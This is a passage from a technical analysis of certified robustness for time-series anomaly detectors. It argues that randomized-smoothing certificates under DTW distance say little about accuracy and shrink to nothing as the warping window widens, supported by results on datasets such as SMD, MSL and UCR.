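| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.423 | 0.525 | 0.598 |
| UCR-1 | 0.761 | 0.948 | 0.949 |

The largest gain is 18.7 percentage points, on UCR-1. Liu and colleagues conclude that guarantees need to use DTW, but computing a certificate doesn't change a detector's output. The gain must come from differences between the two smoothing methods, such as the use of the median or the denoising step, or from variation between runs. This variation seems considerable, because on MSL the smoothed detector did better under attack than without one. The certificate also doesn't guarantee the scores in the table, because the attack limit of 1.0 is far above the average certified radius on these datasets, which was between 0.057 and 0.177 for COUTA.

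A certificate also doesn't show that an output is correct. On a dataset of credit-card transactions, the smoothed COUTA detector received a certificate for 99.86% of windows but had an F1 score of only 0.003.

#### Why a wide warping window removes the guarantee

A wider window can only raise the top of the envelope and lower the bottom, so the slacks and $R$ grow. Once $R$ reaches $r$, the certified radius is zero. When the window widened from 2 to 10 on SMD, the share of inputs with a certificate fell from 82.75% to 71.05% for 50-step inputs and from 48.50% to 33.33% for 200-step inputs.

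When the window covers the whole input, every slack is at least half the signal's range. For 50 steps and a range of 1, $R$ is at least $\sqrt{50}/2 \approx 3.5$, far above the largest $r$ that 1,000 copies can support at the default noise level. Extra channels also increase $R$ because each adds its own slack. MSL has 55 channels, so a 50-step input contains 2,750 values, and a certificate is possible only if their typical slack is below about 0.023. Only almost flat recordings meet that condition, and re-timing barely changes them.

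A tighter lower bound than LB_Keogh would be of limited help. When a spike of height 1 moves by one step, the DTW distance between the two series is zero, but their Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If smoothing guarantees robustness only up to a Euclidean distance of 1.23, no positive DTW radius can follow from it. More noise would extend that distance but also hide the signal. COUTA's F1 score on SMD fell from 0.624 at the default setting to 0.315 with $\sigma = 2$. Smoothing over randomly re-timed copies might work better, with a certificate that limits the time offsets directly instead of the DTW distance.
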